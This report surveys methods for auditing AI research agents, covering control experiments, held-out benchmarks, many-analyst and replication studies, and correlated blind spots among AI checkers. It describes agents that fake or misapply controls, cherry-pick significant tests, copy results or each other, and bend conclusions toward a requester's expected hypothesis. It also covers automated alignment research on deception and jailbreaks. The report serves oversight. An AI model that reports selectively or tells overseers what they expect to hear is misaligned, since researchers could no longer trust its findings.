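According to the abstract, an affirmative conclusion was not well supported in six of the 11 datasets. In five of those six, the agent's average answer was "no", so they do not amount to six false discoveries. Running the agent only once is risky, because at least one run on every dataset answered "yes". Rewolinski and colleagues read the analyses that had found strong effects in shuffled data and attributed those results to the agent misunderstanding statistical significance, or trying several tests and relying on the one with the lowest p-value.

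Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't replace the control. A supervising agent estimated how often a repeat analysis would give a more positive answer, and its estimates correlated only weakly with what happened (correlations of 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data).

The team also planted signals of known strength, and the agent's answers generally became more positive as the signal grew. But the agent tended to say "yes" to some very weak signals. When the comparison data contained a planted signal that explained 1% of the variation, two of the five datasets that had passed no longer passed.

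*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) tests its claim checker, ARATest, on planted errors. ARATest turns a claim into a fixed rule, such as "A beats B on these four datasets", and applies it to the reported tables or to new runs by an agent. It caught all 553 errors planted in tables and raised no false alarms on 19 correct cases. Two AI judges given the same evidence caught 342 and 319 of the errors. With only 19 correct cases, ARATest's false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%. The detection result also applies only to claims that fit a rule, and the team could match just 54 of 243 claims to both a faithful rule and the evidence to test it.

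The new runs had no planted errors, so they have no detection rate. The agent reran released code from two papers, and four of six tests held and two were inconclusive. If one of these runs contradicts a claim, He and colleagues treat the result as feedback, because the agent may have run the wrong experiment.

Few studies seem to report detection rates for controls that agents choose. *OmniScientist* (2026) has its agent run at least four analyses per study, including controls such as baselines and ablations, and records every test the agent tries. Its automated check confirms that the agent opened the data and that the figures match the execution record, which is easier than judging whether the agent chose the right controls. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) lists Curie, a system that plans experiments around explicit causal assumptions.

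*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes an encouraging case. Measurements by the agents met all ten accuracy criteria the agents had set in advance but failed independent controls. The agents kept the verdict "inconclusive" and changed the measurement procedure without relaxing the criteria. A single episode is little evidence of how often agents would respond this way.

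### Held-out tests of automated alignment research

New test data matters most when an agent works directly to raise a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in small language models. The study covered ten behaviours, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents tried about 150 methods to raise scores on three to five benchmarks.

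The agents never saw the test questions. They submitted trained models to a separate program, which returned only overall scores. A further benchmark was kept out of the search, and the operating system blocked the agents from reading its files. For all ten behaviours, the method with the best search score also beat the original model on this held-out benchmark. This test was stronger for some behaviours than for others. For prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads), the held-out benchmark put the model in a new setting with tools, but for power seeking it used other games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised for.

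Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to pick one of the leading methods for each behaviour. They acknowledge that this turned the held-out benchmark into a validation set, so they ran another test with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents conversations to provoke the behaviour and a judge scores the replies. The chosen methods beat the original models on almost every behaviour and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the conversations and judged the replies, so any bias in that model would affect the whole test. In later experiments on larger models, the agents optimised the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test there.

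One experiment shows that an auditor without the held-out data would have overestimated how well a method worked. Agents that optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one benchmark they had not optimised for and −11.9% on another, where it made the model worse.

A model that refuses every request is this study's equivalent of a constant predictor, because it looks safe on a jailbreak benchmark. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. When agents optimised only one jailbreak benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%.

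Chen and colleagues used a weaker check for lost ability. It rejected a method only if the model's score on a general test fell clearly below the original's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, yet all ten models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

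### Fake, misapplied and weak controls

The expected result of a control is known in advance, which makes it easy to invent. An agent can report 50% accuracy on shuffled labels without running anything, so the auditor should find the run in the logs or repeat it. Real results also vary by chance. With 200 balanced items, a clean run scores exactly 50.0% only about 6% of the time, so three runs in a row at 50.0% would be suspicious.

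A control can also run without testing anything. If the agent trains the real model for 20 passes and the shuffled-label model for one, the second model may score 50% only because it had no time to exploit a leak. Removing a component can make it look more important than it is if the agent tuned the other settings for the full method and doesn't retune them.

Errors in the statistics are harder to see. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, compares a measured value of 0.719 with the values from 100 random pairs of directions. It places the measured value at the 8th percentile, so about eight random pairs scored as low or lower, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.09. The paper instead reports p < 0.0001 and calls the result significant, although a comparison with 100 random pairs can't give a p-value below about 0.01. The tiny p-value may come from testing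 whether the average of the random pairs differs from 0.719, rather than how often a random pair scores that low. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that agents may make subtle errors even on well-defined hypothesis tests, so an auditor should recalculate a control's p-value from the individual runs.

A planted effect has to be about as large as the effect the paper claims. A setup that detects a planted gain of ten points could still miss a claimed gain of half a point.

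## Independent replication and many-analyst studies

Control experiments test the setup that the agent built, while a replication replaces part of it. The replacement can be new code, new data, or new analytic choices, such as a different set of control variables. Changing the analytic choices shows whether the conclusion depends on one defensible option among many. As with control experiments, it's better to change one thing at a time.

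### Many teams, one dataset

In a many-analyst study, several teams get the same data and the same question. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (11% lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and peers' ratings of the analyses did not readily explain the differences in results, so an auditor could not have spotted the outliers from the analysts' credentials.

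Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran a similar study of brain imaging in 2020. They gave 70 teams scans of 108 people making risky decisions, and each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions. The share of teams that answered yes ranged from about 6% to 84% across the questions, and was between 22% and 37% on five of them, according to the commentary *The Failure of Blobology*.

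The commentary attributes part of the disagreement to the yes-or-no format. Two teams with p-values of .04 and .06 have nearly the same result but give opposite answers. An auditor should therefore compare the teams' estimates before comparing their answers.

### How to read the spread

A confidence interval reflects how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, while the spread across teams reflects different analytical choices on the same sample. Agreement among 29 teams doesn't amount to 29 independent confirmations, because any fault in the data affects all of them. The median isn't necessarily the best estimate either, since a popular choice can be a poor one. The interquartile range (the middle half of the estimates) is a steadier summary of the spread than the full range, which depends on the two most extreme teams and tends to widen as more teams join.

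The auditor should then sort the estimates by the choices behind them. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 AI agents estimated yearly trends in the trading of a large stock fund. Their estimates for volume had an interquartile range of 10.7 percentage points a year. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a median rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a median fall of 4.6%. Within each group, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 points. The two groups were answering different questions, so readers of a paper that reports only that "volume rose" can't tell which question it answered.

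### AI analysts compared with human teams

Gao and Xiao modelled their study on one in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses about financial markets. The two groups analysed different data, so the spread of their results can't be compared directly, but their methods can. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's AI agents fitted a linear trend. None measured relative changes, as 58% of the human teams did, though the wording of the agents' instructions may have favoured fitting trends. The agents' methods also varied with the underlying model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents based on Claude Sonnet chose one family of measures and all those based on Claude Opus chose another. Many runs of one model can therefore agree for reasons that have little to do with the data.

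In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the data from a 2022 many-analyst study of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran each agent 20 times and compared the runs with 20 of the original human teams.

| Group | Estimates | Significantly negative | Not significant | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
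| Human teams | 342 | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| Codex | 359 | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Code | 1,058 | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |

The percentages give each team or run equal weight. Codex's results look much like the human ones. Claude Code produced about three times as many estimates but far fewer significantly positive ones, so running more analyses did not produce a wider spread. Both agents also varied their choice of countries less than the human teams did. Eastern Europe was included in 5% of Codex runs and 10% of Claude Code runs, compared with 25% of the human teams' analyses.

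The original study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, also shows why an auditor should recalculate the figures in even careful papers. It reports that 23 of 89 team conclusions (28.5%) supported the hypothesis, but the correct percentage is 25.8%.

### Steering the analysts

Agents can also produce the result that the person running them expects. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four language models to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the soccer data. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging instructions than under the most sceptical ones. An AI auditor that read each run's full record rejected 57% of the runs with the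 most encouraging instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones, but support still varied with the instructions among the runs that passed. In pilot runs, some agents recalled the published soccer findings instead of analysing the data, so a famous dataset is a poor test of independence.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration and had each fit 100 models and report one. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. The groups' estimates were nearly identical at first, moved apart as the agents explored, and moved further apart when the agents chose which model to report. There was little sign of this in the final reports. Across four research questions, 86% of the reports passed an AI review, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of 40.

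Alizadeh and colleagues also gave agents an anti-immigration belief, but the agents' average estimates hardly changed. This is compatible with the result from Miao and colleagues, who compared the single estimate each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which would hide selection. The models also differed. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results closest to the hypothesis, its estimates still barely moved, but it declared support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. Codex increased only from three runs to five.

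Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If agents log 200 plausible analyses and four give an effect at least as large as the paper's, m is about 0.02. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the about 5% expected if people and agents drew from the same pool of analyses. People may have selected extreme results, but agents may also explore a narrower range of analyses than people do, which would make ordinary human analyses look extreme.

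### Listing the choices in advance

An auditor can also ask one agent to list the defensible analysis choices instead of running many agents to see which choices they make. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published papers. A second agent removed invalid options and fixed the statistical test before any estimates were made, and a third ran the remaining combinations, 1,755 analyses in total. For most papers, most analyses gave an effect in the published direction, but significance was less stable. For two papers, no combination gave a significant result in the published direction.

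A low score doesn't refute a paper, because the method counts every combination equally and some failures come from a stricter test that the agents chose. The list of choices can also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' agents fell outside the fixed list used to classify them. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which applies a similar approach, acknowledges that one AI auditor rated each paper's options only once, so nobody knows how much a second rating would change the outcome.

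### Adversarial replication

In adversarial replication, a second party tries to break the claim, and may appear to succeed even when the claim is sound. A critic who runs 20 independent tests on a true claim, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of finding at least one false failure. An AI critic told to refute a claim might also reach the requested verdict from unremarkable estimates, as Claude Code did when told to support one.

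A written brief reduces both risks if the two sides agree on it before the critic runs anything. This invented example covers a claim that a new method beats a baseline.

| Part of the brief | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new method is 1.2 points more accurate than the baseline on the named test set |
| Permitted changes | New seeds, and up to 30 settings for each method, chosen on validation data |
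| Main test | Average difference in accuracy over 40 new seeds per method |
| Smallest gain that matters | 0.5 points |
| Claim fails | The whole 95% interval for the gain is below 0.5 |
| Claim stands | The whole interval is above 0.5 |
| Inconclusive | The interval includes 0.5 |
| Evidence for any other objection | File and line, or a command that shows the fault |
| Record | Every test the critic ran, including those the claim passed |

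The number of seeds needs a calculation too, because a brief with too few makes the claim almost impossible to refute. The tolerance formula for reruns also gives the distance from the measured gain to either end of the interval, with a slightly smaller $t$ because both methods' seeds help estimate the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and ten seeds per method, the distance is 0.47 points, so the claim would fail only if the measured gain were below 0.03. With 40 seeds per method, the distance is 0.22 points, and the claim would fail if the measured gain were below 0.28.

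The brief should also make "no fault found" an acceptable answer, and payment shouldn't depend on finding a fault. Before trusting the critic, the auditor can give it a few claims known to be sound and count its false objections. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* shows why this test matters. The research agents in that study used a separate AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision. Human experts also rejected the final papers, so it is unclear whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

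The authors, or an agent acting for them, should be able to answer each objection in writing, and a third party should decide each dispute. In Gao and Xiao's system, the agent that wrote the code had to fix or rebut each major finding before anyone reported a result. One reviewing agent caught a "placebo" test that was contaminated by the real effect but would have produced plausible numbers.

### Collaboration between researchers who disagree

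In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views design a test together and agree in advance what each outcome would mean. Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the idea in psychology, had reported that happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and reported in 2023 that the levelling-off appears only among the least happy people. Both earlier papers had missed part of this pattern, and neither man would probably have looked for it alone.

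The same procedure could work when two people disagree about an agent's paper. Each writes down a prediction and the result that would change their mind, and someone neutral runs the test. Letting AI agents hold the discussion is riskier. When Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five top-rated reports, the interquartile range shrank by 80% to 99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, mostly because the agents copied the reports. An earlier round of written AI reviews had left the spread almost unchanged. In trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied each other's output. If agents represent the two sides, they should commit to their predictions before seeing each other's work.

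### Reimplementation without the code

An agent can also rebuild a study from its method description and data, without the original code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Benjamin Kohler and colleagues tested this on 48 economics and political science papers that other researchers had already reproduced. A language model described each paper's methods without the results and made blank copies of its tables. The agent then wrote its own code to fill in the tables. The team hid the results because, in early versions, agents that could see them often copied them. The team also checked which files the agents had opened and searched the agents' code for typed-in results.

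The team tried seven combinations of language model and agent software. The reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the originals in 75% to 91% of cases, while guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. These rates leave out missing coefficients. The best combination, GPT-5.4 with OpenCode, produced 86% of the coefficients it was assessed on, so it got the sign right for about 78% of the full set. Even the best systems earned the top grade, which requires values within about 2% of the originals, on only about a quarter of the tables.

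The team then traced the differences to their causes.

| Cause | Example | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Paper leaves out or misstates a step | The paper doesn't say which code stands for Democrats in the data | Run each plausible reading, or ask for the code |
| Agent makes a mistake | The agent picks the wrong one of several similar datasets | Correct it and rerun |
| Method description loses a detail | The description omits a filter that the paper states | Compare the description with the paper |
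| Data are missing | The original package lacks a restricted file | Mark the claim as blocked |

Underspecified papers were the most common cause of differences, followed by agent errors. This ranking is uncertain because a language model assigned the causes. Human checkers confirmed 49 of 53 differences as meaningful but only 33 of 49 causes, and were unsure about another ten. A stronger agent can also hide a gap in the paper by guessing correctly. In the example about Democrats, Claude Code assumed that the code was 100, while OpenCode with GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200.

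A failed replication usually comes from a gap in the paper or a mistake by the agent. An auditor can tell which by having more than one agent reimplement the study and running each agent more than once. If the agents disagree about a detail the paper omits, the paper is probably at fault. If one run differs from the rest, the agent probably made a mistake. Repeat runs are essential because the same agent can produce different results. When Kohler's team reran the same agent, 25% to 32% of the coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

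To measure how much the original code helps, Alizadeh and colleagues asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 coefficients from an earlier immigration paper with increasing amounts of information. With the code, both agents matched every estimate. With the methods alone, they almost never matched the exact numbers, but Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69% of the coefficients and Codex for 78%. One detail missing from the methods was that the value 999,996 in the income data meant "no answer". An agent that read it as an income would treat those respondents as very rich.

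Machine-learning experiments are harder to rebuild than these regressions. No agent reproduced more than 15% of the papers in RECLAIM's tier without released code, so failing to reimplement such a paper is weak evidence against it.

### Human, AI-assisted and AI-led teams

*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) reports an Institute for Replication experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it do the checking with minimal guidance. Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, and both did much better than AI-led teams.

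Human-only teams found the most major errors, followed by AI-assisted teams, which found 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams. AI-led teams were also 25 percentage points behind in proposing good robustness checks and 33 points behind in carrying them out. The later journal version is titled *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*.

The part about reproduction is out of date. Claude Code and Codex can now reproduce a large share of social science findings by themselves (see the section on rerunning experiments), and Gao and Xiao's system recovered the main estimates of all ten papers they tested, although they had chosen papers with usable data and code. The part about errors may still hold. An agent can recover a published number without noticing that the analysis behind it is wrong, so newer reproduction rates are weak evidence of skill at finding errors. Until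 someone repeats the comparison with current agents, an auditor can let an agent do the rerun but should have a person look for major errors.

### Agents and authors on the same unpublished question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues evaluated AI agents by having them attempt research questions that people had already studied. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model credits. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have found the answers online. Members of the original research teams, who had worked on the same questions for months, then reviewed the agents' papers.

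The reviewers scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, and their early hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. But they abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal exists. Reproducing such a paper's numbers would not reveal this fault, because the tests did fail as reported. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions showed similar weaknesses.

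Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, one of the agents showed the value of a fair comparison. After an AI reviewer rejected its first draft, the agent gave a competing method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its main claim.

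## When AI checkers share the blind spots of AI authors

Most automated audits use one language model to check what another has written. A checker that would have made the same mistake as the author is likely to miss it. A shared blind spot is an error that several AI systems miss because they fail in similar ways, so adding more such systems does little to expose it.

AI authors and AI checkers can share blind spots for several reasons. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. If many online tutorials scale a dataset before splitting it, which leaks test data into training, an agent may copy the mistake, and a checker that learned from the same tutorials may accept it as normal practice. Models from one vendor probably have even more in common. Two checkers with the same instructions will tend to skip whatever the instructions leave out. And if every checker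 has only the PDF, none can tell a real experiment from an invented one that is reported consistently.

### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. To allow for dependence, score each error 1 if a checker misses it and 0 if the checker finds it. Each checker's scores then have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The covariance between the two sets of scores is the joint miss rate $J$ minus 0.09, and dividing it by 0.21 gives their correlation $r$. Therefore

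$$J = 0.09 + 0.21\,r.$$

| Correlation between misses | Errors both miss, per 100 | Errors the second checker adds, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 13.2 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | 25.8 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker is worth half as much as an independent one. For checkers with different miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the formula is

$$J = m_1 m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

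Correlation between checkers increases the share of errors they both miss by a larger factor when each checker is more accurate. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors, 0.25% of errors would get past both if their misses were independent, but 2.6% would if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. An auditor who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the remaining errors about tenfold.

### Measured correlations between models

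Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably exceed 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

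The researchers also used one model as a judge, grading the others against its answers. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. An AI checker that relies on its own knowledge to review an AI author's claims can also accept errors that it shares with the author.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity between models with a correction for accuracy, because two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will still both be right on 81% of questions. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. All nine models tested as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the team accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct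 and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

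The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. However, a majority vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time on these pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

A panel's average correlation $\bar r$ also gives its effective size, the number of independent judges that would carry the same statistical information:

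$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar r}.$$

For the three models above, the effective size is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39 and the effective size was 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree.

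Other tasks show similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although unforeseeable events would account for part of that. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one AI judge of a cheaper kind.

These studies show that agreement between models from different vendors is weaker evidence than it looks. None of them measured which errors models miss in research papers, though, so an auditor can't simply put 0.56 into the formula.

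### Voting and pooling

How an auditor combines opinions matters as much as how many there are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted the correct models.

When looking for errors, an auditor can avoid this by treating every flag from any checker as a lead. Counted this way, the eleven systems in Litvak's test found 93 of 100 planted errors, while the best single system found 71. This also produces more false alarms. If two checkers each flag 10% of sound claims independently, 19% of sound claims will get at least one flag. The auditor should then settle each flag by opening the relevant file, even if two checkers agree, because models can also share a false alarm.

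### Same-model and cross-model review

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and plant five errors in each. Claude then reviewed the pieces in fresh sessions, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. A program matched their comments to the 150 errors. In the first run, with only the finished pieces to review, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85.

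Claude missed 62.7% of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. If their misses were independent, both models would have missed about 54 errors. They both missed 65, which gives a correlation of about 0.31. Their misses were far from independent, but GPT-5.4 still caught 29 errors beyond the 56 Claude caught.

One review each from Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). But GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model, since Claude's other two runs found just 37 and 29 errors. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces with complete data. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be chance.

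Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite the study as showing that a reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. The second version of the paper more cautiously says that the design can't separate their effects. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so a different vendor alone is no reason to choose a weaker model. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer only raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

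On tutorials, all six set-ups with a different model beat all four with the same model, but on code a fresh Claude session scored highest. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation worked significantly worse than a single review in a fresh session.

Different models also raise their own false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to the reviewer's own assumptions, and 136 of those were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. Claude Code made the same kind of mistake when it reported to Agents4Science that GPT-5 didn't exist.

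The study has weaknesses that could affect the comparison. A program matched review comments to error descriptions written in Korean, and Song didn't check the matches by hand. Because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Song also excluded one run in which Claude reviewed in the original conversation, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

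### A second judge for *Into the Unknown*

The regrading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, mentioned at the start, shows how much two capable judges can differ on research papers. Claude-Opus-5.5 passed 12 of the 30 submissions on integrity, and GPT-6-Astra passed six. Five submissions passed with both judges.

| Developer of the research agent | Submissions | Integrity criteria failed, GPT-6-Astra | Integrity criteria failed, Claude-Opus-5.5 |
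|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The order of the three groups is the same, but Claude was more lenient with all of them and most lenient with Anthropic's own agents. This could be favouritism, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model may not be the only cause.

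The two judges agreed on individual integrity criteria 81% of the time. Because most criteria pass, judges who passed and failed criteria at random, each at its own usual rate, would still have agreed about 70% of the time. Each judge agreed with itself at least 93% of the time when it graded a submission again. GPT-6-Astra's four readings of each submission in *Into the Unknown* therefore remove random slips, but they can't correct a consistent tendency to be too strict or too lenient.

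Nobody examined the 438 criteria on which the judges disagreed, so it's unclear which judge was right more often. An auditor with two judges should have a person read a sample of these disagreements, and also some criteria that both judges passed, since both may have missed the same errors.

### What makes a check more independent

| Change | What it can catch | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
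| Model from another vendor | One model's particular gaps | Mistakes common to most models |
| Different evidence, such as logs | Errors that leave no trace in the paper | False entries in the logs |
| Fixed code | Arithmetic and tracing errors that a model glosses over | Anything its rules don't cover |
| Running the experiment | Reported numbers that the code doesn't produce | Faults in the code itself |
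| Person checking a random sample | Errors that every AI checker approved | Rare errors, and those the person doesn't recognise |

Giving an AI checker different evidence probably helps more than choosing one from a different vendor. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor needed the logs and code to do better than chance, and a second model given only the same PDF would have lacked them too.

But the new evidence has to come from outside the author's work. Claude-Fable-5's completion checker relied on an incomplete list of runs, and any model that relied on the same list would have missed the same four experiments.

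Fixed code can make different mistakes from a language model. In the earlier comparison by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, their number checker accepted six of 35 unsupported numbers and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 11, but only one got past both. If the two checkers' errors were independent, we would expect about two. The comparison therefore shows no sign of a shared blind spot, although the counts are too small to rule one out.

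A person can measure the errors that all the AI checkers miss by checking a random sample of the claims they all approved. If all 60 claims in a sample are sound, the error rate among the approved claims is probably below 5%. If two out of 50 are wrong, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

### Estimating the overlap with planted errors

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the judges' shared mistakes before relying on their consensus. In an audit, planted errors can serve as these examples.

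1. Choose a few papers similar to the ones under audit, with their code and logs, and plant errors of the types that matter. A person, or a model that isn't on the panel, should write them, because a model may find its own errors easier to recognise.
2. Run each checker separately, so that none sees another's findings.
3. For each error, record which checkers found it, and confirm the matches by hand.
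4. Count the errors that all the checkers missed, in total and for each type.

Suppose two checkers each find 70 of 100 planted errors, including 60 that both find. Together they find 80, so the joint miss rate is 20% and the correlation between their misses is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.52. With only 100 errors, the true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%.

Counts of missed errors by type can be more useful than the total. If 20 of the 100 errors are omissions that neither checker ever finds, and each checker independently misses ten of the other 80, about 21 errors get past both checkers, nearly all of them omissions. A third checker of the same kind would add almost nothing, but a fixed list of questions about missing information might find many of the omissions.

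Planted errors may make a panel look more independent than it is, because an agent's own errors are more likely than planted ones to come from assumptions the checkers share. Adding real errors from earlier audits of the same agent would make the test more realistic.

Without planted errors, an auditor can estimate the number of missed errors from the overlap between two checkers on the real paper, but the estimate will be too low if the checkers share a blind spot. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. It assumes that the two catches are independent. For the first run of Claude and GPT-5.4 in Song's study, it gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. The two models had found 85 between them, so an auditor would conclude that about 17 remained, when there were 65.

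## What checking costs and how to spend a fixed budget

Every extra checker uses machine time to run experiments, money for language model calls, or expert hours for human judgment. Research agents mostly use the first two. An audit can use all three, and expert hours are usually the scarcest.

### Hours to generate, minutes to judge

Lee and colleagues report in *Into the Unknown* that the nine agents took 1,942.81 hours to produce the 135 submissions, and that evaluating them took 62.95 hours. That is about 14.4 hours to generate each submission and 28 minutes to evaluate it, a ratio of about 31 to 1.

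The main text doesn't state whether the 62.95 hours cover all four of the judge's readings. If they do, each reading took about seven minutes. If they cover only one, the four readings together took nearly two hours and the ratio falls to about 8 to 1. Either way, the judge worked from the paper, code and logs, and had far too little time to repeat the experiments.

These figures also leave out some GPU and labor costs. For six of the 15 problems, the agents had a machine with eight H200 GPUs. An agent that kept all eight busy for 14.4 hours would use 115 GPU-hours, or about $230 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume for the older H100. The 62.95 hours of checking don't include the time the scientists spent going through the task descriptions and rubrics line by line. An auditor without a rubric would first have to write one.

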